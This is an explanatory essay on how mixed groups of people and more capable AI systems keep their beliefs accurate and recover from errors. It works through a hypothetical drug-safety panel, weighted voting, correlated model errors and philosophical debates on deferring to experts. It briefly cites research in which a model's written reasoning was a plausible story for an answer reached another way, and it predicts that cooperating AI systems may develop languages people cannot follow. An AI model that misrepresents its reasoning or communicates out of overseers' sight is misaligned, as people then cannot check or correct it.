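# How groups of people and more capable AI systems can keep their beliefs accurate and correct their errors

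## What does it mean for a mixed group of people and AI to be resilient?

A mixed group is a set of people and AI systems that form beliefs or make decisions together. Examples include a hospital committee that consults a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language) before each ruling, and a team of forecasters who share their research with AI agents. Researchers often study such groups under the name hybrid intelligence, the attempt to combine human and artificial capabilities. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this research in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* and stress that people and machines do not automatically complement each other. Much depends on how people interpret the machine's behaviour, divide the tasks and decide when to rely on it. The researchers add that this interdependence can also produce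 correlated errors, where members make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance.

The difficulty grows when the AI members know much more and reason much better than the people. Such a group may answer more questions correctly than any group of people could, yet lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Philosophers who study how people learn from one another have worked on an older version of this problem, and economists, experimental psychologists and computer scientists have more recently studied parts of it.

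### The drug-safety panel

Suppose a panel of five people and one AI advises hospitals on the safety of medicines. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a drug raises the risk of liver damage in patients over 65. On this hypothetical panel, each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time. The capability gap is the difference between how well the AI members and the human members do the task at hand, which here is 25 percentage points. The gap could be smaller, or favor the people, if the panel had to judge whether the nurses on a busy ward will follow a new warning.

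Real gaps are just as uneven. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting world events, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms cautions that tournament placings are closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that the team of professional forecasters had beaten the team of bots in every comparison to date.

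How well AI forecasts also depends on the type of question. A conditional question is about how one event would change the chances of another. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. A drug-safety panel faces conditional questions all the time (if hospitals stop using this drug, will more patients die of the disease it treats?), so its members would learn less than they might hope from an AI's high score on ordinary questions.

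### Resilience and recoverability

Epistemic resilience is a group's capacity to keep its beliefs accurate when a member, a source or the environment fails. Recoverability is the narrower capacity to detect a false belief the group has already adopted and return to an accurate one.

Writers on AI still use "resilience" in different senses. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) uses the word to mean people's capacity to adapt to disruption and function effectively again, which requires that people can still contest decisions that pass through an AI. Hallgren's unfinished draft, *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience* (2026), applies it to whole societies that remain "adaptive, exploratory, and self-correcting". He contrasts failures that a society recognises and repairs with a lock-in that it can no longer see.

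The most exact definition comes from engineering. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a fact that every member of a network knows. In the panel's terms, let it be that a certain tablet is safe at the standard dose. At time *t*ᵥ the world changes: the manufacturer alters the coating, the tablet dissolves too fast, and the standard dose is no longer safe. Let *t*ᵣ be the first moment after the change at which every member knows the new fact. The recovery time is then

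*t*ᵣ − *t*ᵥ,

and it is infinite if that moment never comes. Durability is the length of time after *t*ᵣ for which all the members go on believing the new fact. A network counts as epistemically resilient if it recovers within a set limit α and then holds the accurate belief for at least a set period β. The two requirements pull against each other. Members who revise their beliefs on thin evidence recover quickly but may soon have to revise again, while members who wait for better evidence recover late and are more likely to settle on something true.

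Alshammari and Bennis wrote this definition for machines such as vehicles and sensors, and it needs adjusting to fit the panel. Each of their agents predicts its next observation, compares the prediction with its sensor readings, and registers a contradiction when the mismatch is large enough, often enough. The panel may have no such signal. If the tablet damages livers slowly, the harm appears years later in patients nobody has followed up. Alshammari and Bennis also start timing when the world changes, but a panel can adopt a false belief without any change in the world. For a mixed group, timing should start when the belief becomes false or when the group adopts it, whichever comes later.

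### Three disturbances

Suppose first that the AI is right 95% of the time overall but wrong on one class of questions. Out of 100 questions, for example, it might miss all four about patients with kidney disease and only one of the other 96. If the panel adopts every answer the AI gives, it too will be right 95% of the time, but wrong on every question about kidney patients. The human members would mostly have answered those four questions correctly if their usual 70% accuracy holds for kidney patients.

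A chess experiment gives some idea of how people cope when good AI advice turns bad. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from people who chose a move, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. For one group, the accuracy of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. This group's final moves were good 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 20.8% in the five trials after it and 32.8% in the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable fall, so they could still choose well on their own but did worse when they followed the advice. Of the 48 participants whose earlier performance was high enough to serve as a baseline, only 8.3% recovered to 90% of it.

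Participants had only ten trials to adapt and worked alone, so the experiment cannot show what a group would have done. But a fall from 80% to 20% should be far easier to notice than a failure on only four questions in a hundred.

A resilient panel still uses good advice from its AI. Liu also reanalysed a study of 244 people who made judgements about art with AI advice, some of it misleading. Those who stayed most accurate when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of about −0.42). Refusing all advice protects a person from bad advice, but it also removes the benefit of having an AI on the panel.

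The panel may also lose the AI altogether, for example if the supplier closes the service or a regulator suspends it. The five people would then decide alone. Their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent and each person were still right 70% of the time, but they may have become less accurate after years of letting the AI do most of the work. They would at least notice the loss and know that they must find a replacement or decide more slowly.

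A third disturbance is a mistake that has already entered the group's records. In January the AI answers, wrongly, that a drug has no effect on heart rhythm, and the panel files the answer among its settled questions. In March the supplier corrects the fault. The AI would now answer correctly, but nobody asks it again because the file lists the question as settled. Meanwhile the panel approves two drug combinations based on the January entry, and hospitals copy all three rulings into their own guidelines. Someone has to discover that the entry is false and then trace which later rulings depended on it, because removing or improving the AI doesn't correct the panel's records or the hospitals' guidelines.

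A more accurate group can be less able to recover from its mistakes. Suppose two panels have the same members. The first always adopts the AI's answer and records only the verdict. The second asks each person to write down an answer with reasons before seeing the AI's, records where each verdict came from, and follows a sample of patients afterwards. Its members sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't, so suppose it is right 92% of the time and the first panel 95%. In an ordinary month, the first panel serves patients better. After the January mistake, though, it has no dissenting notes or contrary patient outcomes to reveal the error, so its recovery time is infinite unless an outsider intervenes. The second panel can check its members' notes and the patient outcomes, though it may still recover slowly. Whether this is worth losing three percentage points of accuracy depends on how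 often lasting errors arise and how much harm they do. A better procedure might not reduce accuracy at all.

### Trusting experts and trusting machines

The first panel is fragile partly because of its epistemic dependence, which means believing something on another's word without being able to check the grounds for it oneself. Such dependence is not a defect in itself. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nearly all expert knowledge rests on it.

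Hardwig imagines that person A has evidence for a claim, while person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing it. He holds that B's belief in the claim is rational even if B has never carried out the inquiry, lacks the training or talent to do so, and cannot assess or even understand A's evidence. Otherwise, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture came to know more, since no individual can check more than a small part of what it knows. He also holds that a layman who insists on making up his own mind against an acknowledged expert is usually less rational than one who defers.

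Experts are in the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then shared the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article came about, and none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any individual in it.

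Philosophers dispute part of this. Hardwig maintains that an expert's word gives a listener a reason to believe a claim but is no evidence that the claim is true. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that thesis but thinks we can still keep Hardwig's main insight, that experts depend on one another. That insight is the part that matters for the drug-safety panel. It is not irrational for the five people to believe the AI on questions they cannot check, just as it is not irrational for them to believe a cardiologist.

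But a layman who trusts a cardiologist has some protection. He can ask other doctors about her, and he can suspect her of bias or bad faith. Hardwig observes that such faults matter less among peers, because peers test one another's arguments and catch those at fault. The layman therefore relies on the expert's colleagues as much as on the expert. When an AI outperforms everyone, it is less clear who its colleagues are.

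Other AIs could give a second opinion, but they may not be independent. The Hindustan Times attributes much of the recent progress in forecasting to a handful of companies that spend huge sums on enlarging their models. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, those systems may converge on the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. A second opinion from such a system would add little. Human doctors also share textbooks and teachers, so AIs differ from them only in degree, though Liu notes that a single model can give the same misleading recommendation to many members of a team at once.

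Human colleagues would have to keep up with the AI and follow its reasoning. The forecaster at Telling the Future estimates that an AI does a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. A panel that checked every step at human speed would lose most of the speed it gained. Today's models can write out their reasoning, but Marchal and colleagues point to research in which the written steps were a plausible story for an answer the model had reached in another way. They also predict that AI systems working together may develop languages and standards of evidence that people cannot understand.

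In the same paper, Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent as an AI system that pursues epistemic goals (such as acquiring information or avoiding error) without sustained human input and actively shapes the information environment around it. The definition depends only on what the system does, so it leaves open whether an AI can hold justified beliefs, which philosophers dispute. An AI that waits for the panel's next yes-or-no question doesn't meet the definition, but it would if the panel let it decide which drugs to investigate and keep the file of settled questions. The mistake about heart rhythm could then enter the records without any person having read it. The paper also proposes safeguards, including signed records of where each claim came from.

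An AI is easier to test on past cases than a cardiologist, who can't deliberately forget how those cases turned out. Forecasting firms can wipe their system's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and run it again on a question whose answer they already know, as the Hindustan Times describes. They can repeat this with different instructions to see what changes. The drug-safety panel could test its AI this way on old cases, including the kidney patients, if someone had recorded those patients as a separate group and noted what happened to them.

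## Does adding people make a stronger AI more accurate?

Adding people can make a stronger AI more accurate if they are often right on the questions the AI gets wrong and the group has a way to act on their dissent. How much they add depends mostly on how independent their errors are of the AI's and of one another's. The usual starting point for working this out is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

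The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) states it for a group with an odd number of members who all have the same better-than-even chance of being right and don't influence one another's votes. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. The drug-safety panel's five people, each 70% accurate, would reach only 84% without their AI. It would take fifteen such people, voting independently, to match the AI's 95%.

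### Weighing unequal votes

The theorem assumes that all members are equally accurate, but the panel's AI is more accurate than its people. If the five people and the AI had one vote each, with ties going to the AI, the panel would be right 94.7% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. To do better than the AI alone, the panel has to give the AI's vote more weight.

How much more follows from the rules of probability. Suppose that before anyone votes, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and that each member is as accurate on questions whose answer is "yes" as on the others. A "yes" from a member who is right with probability *p* then multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by *p*/(1 − *p*). If the members err independently, the group can multiply these factors together, or take logarithms and add them. Each vote therefore gets the weight

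ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the group adopts the answer with the greater total weight. That answer is always the more probable one given the votes, so no other way of combining the same votes can be right more often.

When the members are equally accurate, the rule reduces to majority voting, and a larger majority is more likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of fourteen voters who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

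On the panel, the AI's vote has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and each person's has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If four people disagree with the AI and one agrees, the human votes against it exceed those for it by three, with a combined weight of 2.54. That is less than 2.94, so the AI's answer stands. All five people have a combined weight of 4.24, so they overrule the AI only when they all disagree with it.

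All five people seldom disagree with the AI at once. Out of 10,000 questions, the AI gets 500 wrong, and all five people are right on 84 of those, so the panel corrects the AI's answers. All five are also wrong on 23 of the 9,500 questions the AI gets right, and the panel makes those answers wrong. The net gain of 61 correct answers raises accuracy from 95% to 95.6%.

With fifteen independent people, ten must oppose the AI to overrule it, because a majority of nine to six is again worth only 2.54. The larger panel corrects 361 of the AI's 500 errors and makes 35 right answers wrong, which brings accuracy to 98.3%. Each person is no more accurate than the original five, but there are enough people for their separate errors to cancel out.

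The votes are also useful when they don't change the ruling. At least four of the original five people vote against the AI on 5.6% of questions, and those questions contain 53% of the AI's errors. A panel with time to investigate one question in eighteen would do well to choose these.

### What copying costs

Now suppose each of the fifteen people copies the AI's answer half the time and otherwise uses their own judgement. Each person is then right 35% of the time when the AI is wrong, so ten of them rarely dissent on the same question. If the panel still needs ten dissents to overrule the AI, it corrects only 6 of the 500 errors, and its accuracy falls back to 95.1%.

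Copying the AI makes each person more accurate. Someone who copies it half the time is right on 82.5% of questions instead of 70%. A supervisor who checked the members one at a time would see each of them improve, even though the group had lost nearly all the accuracy it had been adding to the AI.

A panel that knew how often its members copied the AI could recover a little accuracy by weighting their votes. A person who dissents can't have copied the AI, so a dissent keeps its full weight of 0.85, while a vote that agrees with the AI gets only 0.27. With these weights, seven dissents are enough to overrule the AI.

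| Panel | AI errors corrected (of 500) | Right answers spoiled (of 9,500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| AI and 5 independent people, 5 dissents needed | 84 | 23 | 95.6% |
| AI and 15 independent people, 10 dissents needed | 361 | 35 | 98.3% |
| AI and 15 people who copy half the time, 10 dissents needed | 6 | fewer than 1 | 95.1% |
| AI and 15 people who copy half the time, 7 dissents needed | 123 | 34 | 95.9% |

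Hiring more people would not solve the problem. Karge describes a standard model in which voters follow an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. If each person's own judgment is right 70% of the time, a growing crowd is guaranteed to approach 100% accuracy only if each person copies the leader less than about 28.6% of the time. Above that rate, most people tend to vote wrongly when the leader is wrong, and adding people makes a wrong majority more likely in those cases. The correlation between votes can be low even at this threshold, at only about 0.08 for any two votes if the leader is no more accurate than the voters.

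People can lose their independence without deciding to copy anyone. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 17 people watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and judged whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's opinion. One AI responded instantly and was right 78% of the time, and the other took roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds and was right 90% of the time. People were right 87.1% of the time when the fast AI was right, but only 50.2% of the time when it was wrong. The same cue misled many people on the same objects, so their errors became correlated although they never met.

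The effect on teams is less clear. The researchers combined the recorded answers into simulated teams, weighting each answer by response time. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. The researchers conclude that a delay lets people form their own view first, which makes their errors less similar. But the slow AI was also more accurate, and it gave only about fifteen wrong cues in its 150 trials. Individuals were right 61.1% of the time on those trials, and eight independent people at that level would reach only about 73% by simple majority. Less correlation between errors can't by itself explain a perfect score. The experiment is better evidence that a flawed AI can mislead several people at once than that slowing it down protects a team.

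### Can more AIs replace the people?

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a panel that mainly needs independent votes may not get them by adding models from other AI companies, though that would be easier than recruiting ten more people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

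The cost to a vote can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one follows from the other. He converts the average correlation between two members' errors, *φ*, into an effective number of independent votes among *k* members:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above about 2.6. On 1,000 items, the nine models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same error rates would be right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat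 the majority.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of these shared errors may be defensible disagreements with the annotators about ambiguous sentences. Questions of law leave less room for such disagreement, but models share errors there too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

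### Do people and AIs miss the same cases?

Human votes are worth adding only if people make different errors from the AI. The largest test of this is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,133 written patient cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already given on an online platform. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models. Each physician or model could list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers then merged the lists, giving more weight to sources that had done better on a separate set of cases.

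The five models each left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and groups of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. A physician and a model also gave the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models did better than the average physician.

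These physicians and models answered separately, so none could copy another, and the researchers set the weights from measured performance. These conditions are close to the most favourable assumptions in the panel's arithmetic. The capability gap was also small. The physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases and the best model in 34%, whereas the panel's AI misses only 5% of its questions. Adding physicians helped the best model least. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show what physicians would add to a current one. Zöller and colleagues also note that the platform chose its cases partly for their teaching value, and that the gains are probably an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

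Some cases are hard for both people and AI. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite evidence from breast screening that lesions which radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. They recommend that before adopting a system, each hospital measure how often the model and its clinicians are wrong on the same cases, using the hospital's own data. In their hypothetical example, a clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71% of cases. In an audit of 1,000 cases, both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital cannot treat the model as an independent second opinion. Two models with the same overall accuracy could give very different results in such an audit.

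AIs can also copy people. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which a model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician and 3% of the time when it answered before. So if a panel shows its AI the members' opinions before asking for an answer, the panel's most accurate vote may no longer be independent.

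### When people have the last word

Most organisations show a person the AI's answer and let the person decide, rather than merging separate answers by formula. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems it examined. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the people were stronger (*g* = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

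One of the underlying experiments shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's advice. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

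The panel's arithmetic may also help explain the losses. One person who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85 against the AI's 2.94, so if the group has only their votes, the best rule is to follow the AI every time. The combination then can't beat the AI, and overruling it lowers accuracy on average. The person can improve on the AI's accuracy only by knowing something about a particular question that makes them more likely than the AI to be right on it. Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn when they were more likely to be right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, found somewhat better results where participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with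 losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between separate studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis predate today's language models, but newer systems have so far produced similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain in the data.

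A new result in *AutoAnalysis* is that combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. This too is a correlation across experiments, but the panel's case shows how dividing the work could help. If the panel knew that its AI fails on the four questions in every hundred about kidney patients, the five people could vote on those four and leave the other 96 to the AI, which would miss one. The people would get 3.3 of the four right on average, for an overall accuracy of 98.3%. Having fifteen independent people vote on every question would be equally accurate, but this approach needs only five people voting on four questions in every hundred. However, the panel would first have to discover that the AI fails on questions about kidney patients, which is the hard part.

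People can also help by widening a search, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't capture. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players tried to guess a hidden word and scored points for guesses close to it in meaning. Each game had ten rounds, and the best guess from earlier rounds passed to the next player. Some games used only people, some used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and some assigned each round at random to a person or the model. Mixed groups averaged 87.8 points and groups of AIs 65.3. The AIs tended to keep guessing near the best word so far, even when it was a poor one. People tried more distant words, and the AIs did better when they could build on those. Adding a second company's model to the AI groups raised their score to 72.8, so variety among AIs helped, but less than adding people did.

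AI-only groups did worst of all in this game. The results are therefore evidence that people can help a weaker AI when it gets stuck, but the drug-safety panel's AI is much stronger than its people. Human-only groups also caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds. The panel might still see a similar benefit when it has to think of possible causes for an unexpected side effect, before it has a yes-or-no question to vote on.

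### When the gap widens

As AI improves, human votes may add only noise. The arithmetic supports this for small groups. On a panel of five people and one AI, once the AI is right more than about 98.6% of the time, its vote carries more weight than all five human votes combined, so even a unanimous human vote should not overrule it.

A better AI may also get only the hardest questions wrong. Suppose people are still right 70% of the time overall but only half the time on the questions the AI misses. If the panel of five still lets a unanimous dissent overrule the AI, it spoils slightly more right answers than it corrects wrong ones, and its accuracy ends up just below 95%. Anyone deciding whether people are worth consulting should therefore check how often they are right on the questions the AI misses, since their overall accuracy reveals little about that.

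Larger groups remain useful at higher levels of AI accuracy. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, fifteen independent people could still cut its errors from 100 in 10,000 questions to 55 by overruling it whenever at least eleven of them disagreed with it. Accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point, but that matters for decisions such as drug rulings, each of which may affect thousands of patients. This assumes that each person is still right 70% of the time on the questions the AI gets wrong, which nobody has shown.

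A single person may also know something the AI was never told. A hospital pharmacist who has seen patients crush a slow-release tablet may be nearly certain that it is unsafe for them, whatever her accuracy on other questions. Such corrections can be worth having even if they are rare, especially if no other member of the group, human or AI, would have made them. But a vote is a poor way to make them. If one of the five people disagrees with the AI and the other four agree with it, then by the panel's arithmetic the dissenter is right only about once in 240 cases, so the others would be foolish to give way on the vote alone. The pharmacist has to tell them that patients are crushing the tablets, which they can then check.

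## When should people defer to an AI that knows more than they do?

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. If a member of the drug-safety panel has only her own view and the AI's answer to go on, she does best to defer, as the arithmetic of votes showed. Philosophers disagree about what she should then do with her own reasons. The dispute matters to the panel because those reasons may be all it has left if the AI is wrong.

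### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who wrote a book defending belief on authority, thinks the member should set her own reasons aside. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates her view that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons, rather than being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption, an idea Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

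When an authority's answer replaces a person's own reasons, she still has those reasons but doesn't weigh them against the answer. Lackey (2018) illustrates this in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh her hurry against the law. Similarly, a panel member who has read two reports of liver damage would remember them but wouldn't count them against the AI's answer.

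According to Zagzebski, a person can be justified in treating someone as an authority if she judges, thinking as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to reach a true belief by believing the authority than by working the question out herself. It is also enough if she judges, with the same care, that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she works out herself. An AI could be an authority in this sense, since Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation system can be one, although it lacks the trust between persons that gives human authority its full strength.

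The main argument for preemption concerns track records. In the passage Lackey quotes, Raz imagines someone who makes up his own mind first and then gives extra weight to the authority's answer whenever the two differ. He errs only as often as the authority does when the extra weight changes his mind, but as often as before when he keeps his own answer. He can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

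A panel member who mixes her own answers with the AI's can be less accurate than one who always defers to it. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she disagrees with it on 32% of questions, and the AI is right in 89% of those disagreements. If she keeps her own answer in a quarter of them, chosen at random, she will be right on 88.8% of all questions, compared with 95% if she always defers.

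But a person forming a belief can also suspend judgement, unlike a panel that has to vote yes or no. Arnon Keren raised this objection, and Zagzebski agrees that people can do this. A member who suspended judgement whenever she disagreed with the AI would hold a view on only 68% of questions, but nearly 98% of those views would be right. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also declare a question inconclusive, and that how often a person should withhold judgement depends on how much she minds being wrong compared with missing a truth. The panel could postpone some rulings, but hospitals would meanwhile go on prescribing or withholding the drug.

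### Weighing the AI's answer with the rest

Lackey thinks people should treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else they know. This is the total evidence view. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, had already used a similar name for a position on disagreements between equally reliable people. Lackey compares the listener to a juror, who hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict on all the evidence. An expert's word can still practically settle the matter, especially when the listener knows little else about it.

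Much of the dispute is about what to do when an authority says something outrageous. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. The patient trusts her belief that the dose is too high more than her belief that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority for her. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the advice as outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, and preemption forbids that comparison.

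*Preemptive Authority*, by contrast, defends preemption. It argues that sounding outrageous isn't enough reason to reject an expert's judgement, because some outrageous judgements are true, and that the preemption view lets laypeople reject some of them but not all. The same reasoning applies to a very capable AI. The further it is ahead of the panel, the more of its correct answers are likely to sound absurd, so the panel can't safely reject every answer that shocks it.

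Errors outside the authority's domain are a greater danger for the panel because they need not sound odd. Raz's argument starts from a range of cases in which a person can tell that he is wrong more often than the authority. That range is fairly easy to identify for human specialists because people know, for example, that a cardiologist is not the person to ask about a toothache. An AI's competence may not match any familiar specialism. The panel, for example, has no reason to treat questions about kidney patients differently until someone discovers that its AI fails on them.

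Raz also assumes that the person has no other relevant information, but the hospital pharmacist who has seen patients crush their slow-release tablets has some.

Lackey makes two further replies to the track-record argument. First, a person could keep their own reasons but give the authority's word so much weight that they follow it every time, and their record would be the same as if they had replaced those reasons. Second, some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when one knows it is wrong.

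That policy can't lower anyone's accuracy, since nobody can know that a correct answer is wrong. But people can't always tell whether they know something or only feel sure of it. A panel member is right in only 11% of her disagreements with the AI, so overruling it when she feels certain helps only if she feels certain mainly in those cases. A member who has only formed a strong impression from reading the same trials as the AI should be much less confident than the pharmacist.

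Philosophers have not settled this question. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends an authority view against Lackey's criticisms, while *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* argues that neither adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor replacing one's own with them works as a general policy. Adding and replacing differ more over time than they do for a single yes-or-no answer, where the AI's word is usually strong enough evidence to outweigh a group member's own view under either policy.

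Lackey argues that someone who relies on an authority has no need to look for other evidence, hear opposing views or think the question through. If she later rejects the authority, she has very little left to base her beliefs on. The panel would be in this position if its supplier withdrew the AI, or if the members found that the January entry on heart rhythm was false and had no other evidence on the question. Under preemption, they may still collect evidence and keep it on file, but they have little reason to.

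The members may also lose the ability to explain their rulings. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. She is relying on a competent colleague, who told her the diagnosis without details just before the appointment. She may well know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the questions about it that patients expect an expert to answer. A panel member who passes on the AI's verdict to a hospital is in the same position if a doctor there asks whether the verdict also holds for patients on dialysis.

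### How a novice can choose between experts

So far we have assumed the member knows that the AI is a better judge than she is. Often she would have to find that out, or choose between two AIs that disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He thinks a layperson's trust in experts need not be blind, although Hardwig had called it that, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He lists five places where she might find such reasons of her own.

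A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an expert's argument, but she can see whether the expert answers objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce. Such replies are almost no evidence of knowledge in language models, which tend to write quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right. A debate between two AIs would give a novice judge more evidence, if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

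**Agreement.** Further experts count only to the extent that they would have noticed a mistake. Suppose AI *X* says a drug is safe and AI *Y* agrees. In Goldman's analysis, the second answer multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by

P(*Y* agrees, given that *X* is right) / P(*Y* agrees, given that *X* is wrong).

If *Y* is equally likely to agree in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector and gives the example of a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. If *X* is right 95% of the time, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1. Agreement from an independent *Y* with the same accuracy would raise the probability that the drug is safe to 99.7%. But if *Y* agrees 98% of the time when *X* is right and 80% of the time when *X* is wrong, the probability rises only to 95.9%. Coady, in *When experts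 disagree*, argues that non-independent agreement can still have some value and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Either way, the panel would need an audit of shared errors like the one that Amoei and colleagues recommend to hospitals.

**Credentials.** A medical degree also reflects agreement among experts. Goldman treats it as a sign that established experts have found the holder competent in the field's methods and basic facts. An AI can pass the same examinations, but the result is harder to interpret. A doctor who correctly answers questions about kidney disease probably has other abilities that people with that knowledge usually have, such as noticing that a patient's chart is incomplete. An AI might give the same answers without having those abilities. Examiners also can't mark answers that go beyond what they know or can check, so examinations are least informative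 about an AI on the questions where it is furthest ahead of the examiners.

**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI has no salary to protect, but its supplier may sell to drug companies. Even if the supplier is neutral, an AI trained on this literature may have picked up its bias, and so may any other AI the panel consults. Goldman says that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, since the people she would ask for confirmation share it. Hila (2024) also points out in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that outsiders can't examine the training data of proprietary models and have to rely on the companies' own standards.

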